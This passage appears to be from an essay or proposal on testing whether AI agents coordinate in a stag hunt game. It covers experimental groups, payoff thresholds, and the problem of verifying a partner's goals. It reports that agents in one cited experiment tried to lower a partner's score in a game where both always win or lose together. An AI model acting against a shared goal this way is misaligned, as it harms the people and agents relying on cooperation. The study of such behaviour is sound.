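4. The same instructions, with both agents knowing that each has seen the other's.
5. A record of the partner's past choices, with no information about its goal.

Knowing the partner's goal could make a difference in this game. Suppose an agent believes that its partner thinks the agent is 50% likely to hunt stag. A partner that wants the highest score for itself will hunt hare, because it hunts stag only if it thinks the agent is more than 2/3 likely to do so. A partner that wants the highest total score will hunt stag, because its threshold is only 1/6.

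If Mackie is right about rational partners, agents in the fourth group should nearly always hunt stag. If Regan is right that a shared goal doesn't rule out the worse outcome, some pairs in that group may still settle on hunting hare, and the fifth group may do better without knowing anything about goals.

The experimenters would need to pair different models as well as copies, because copies of one model may make the same choice by default. They should also ask each model to choose without telling it about a partner, as Aharon and colleagues did, to measure how often the choices would match anyway.

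Even then, the third and fourth groups would learn only what the partner had been told to do. A model's training also affects what it pursues. In Ashery and colleagues' experiment, for example, agents tried to lower a partner's score in a game where both players always won or lost together. To verify a partner's goal, an agent would need evidence about the partner's behaviour or inner workings as well as its instructions.
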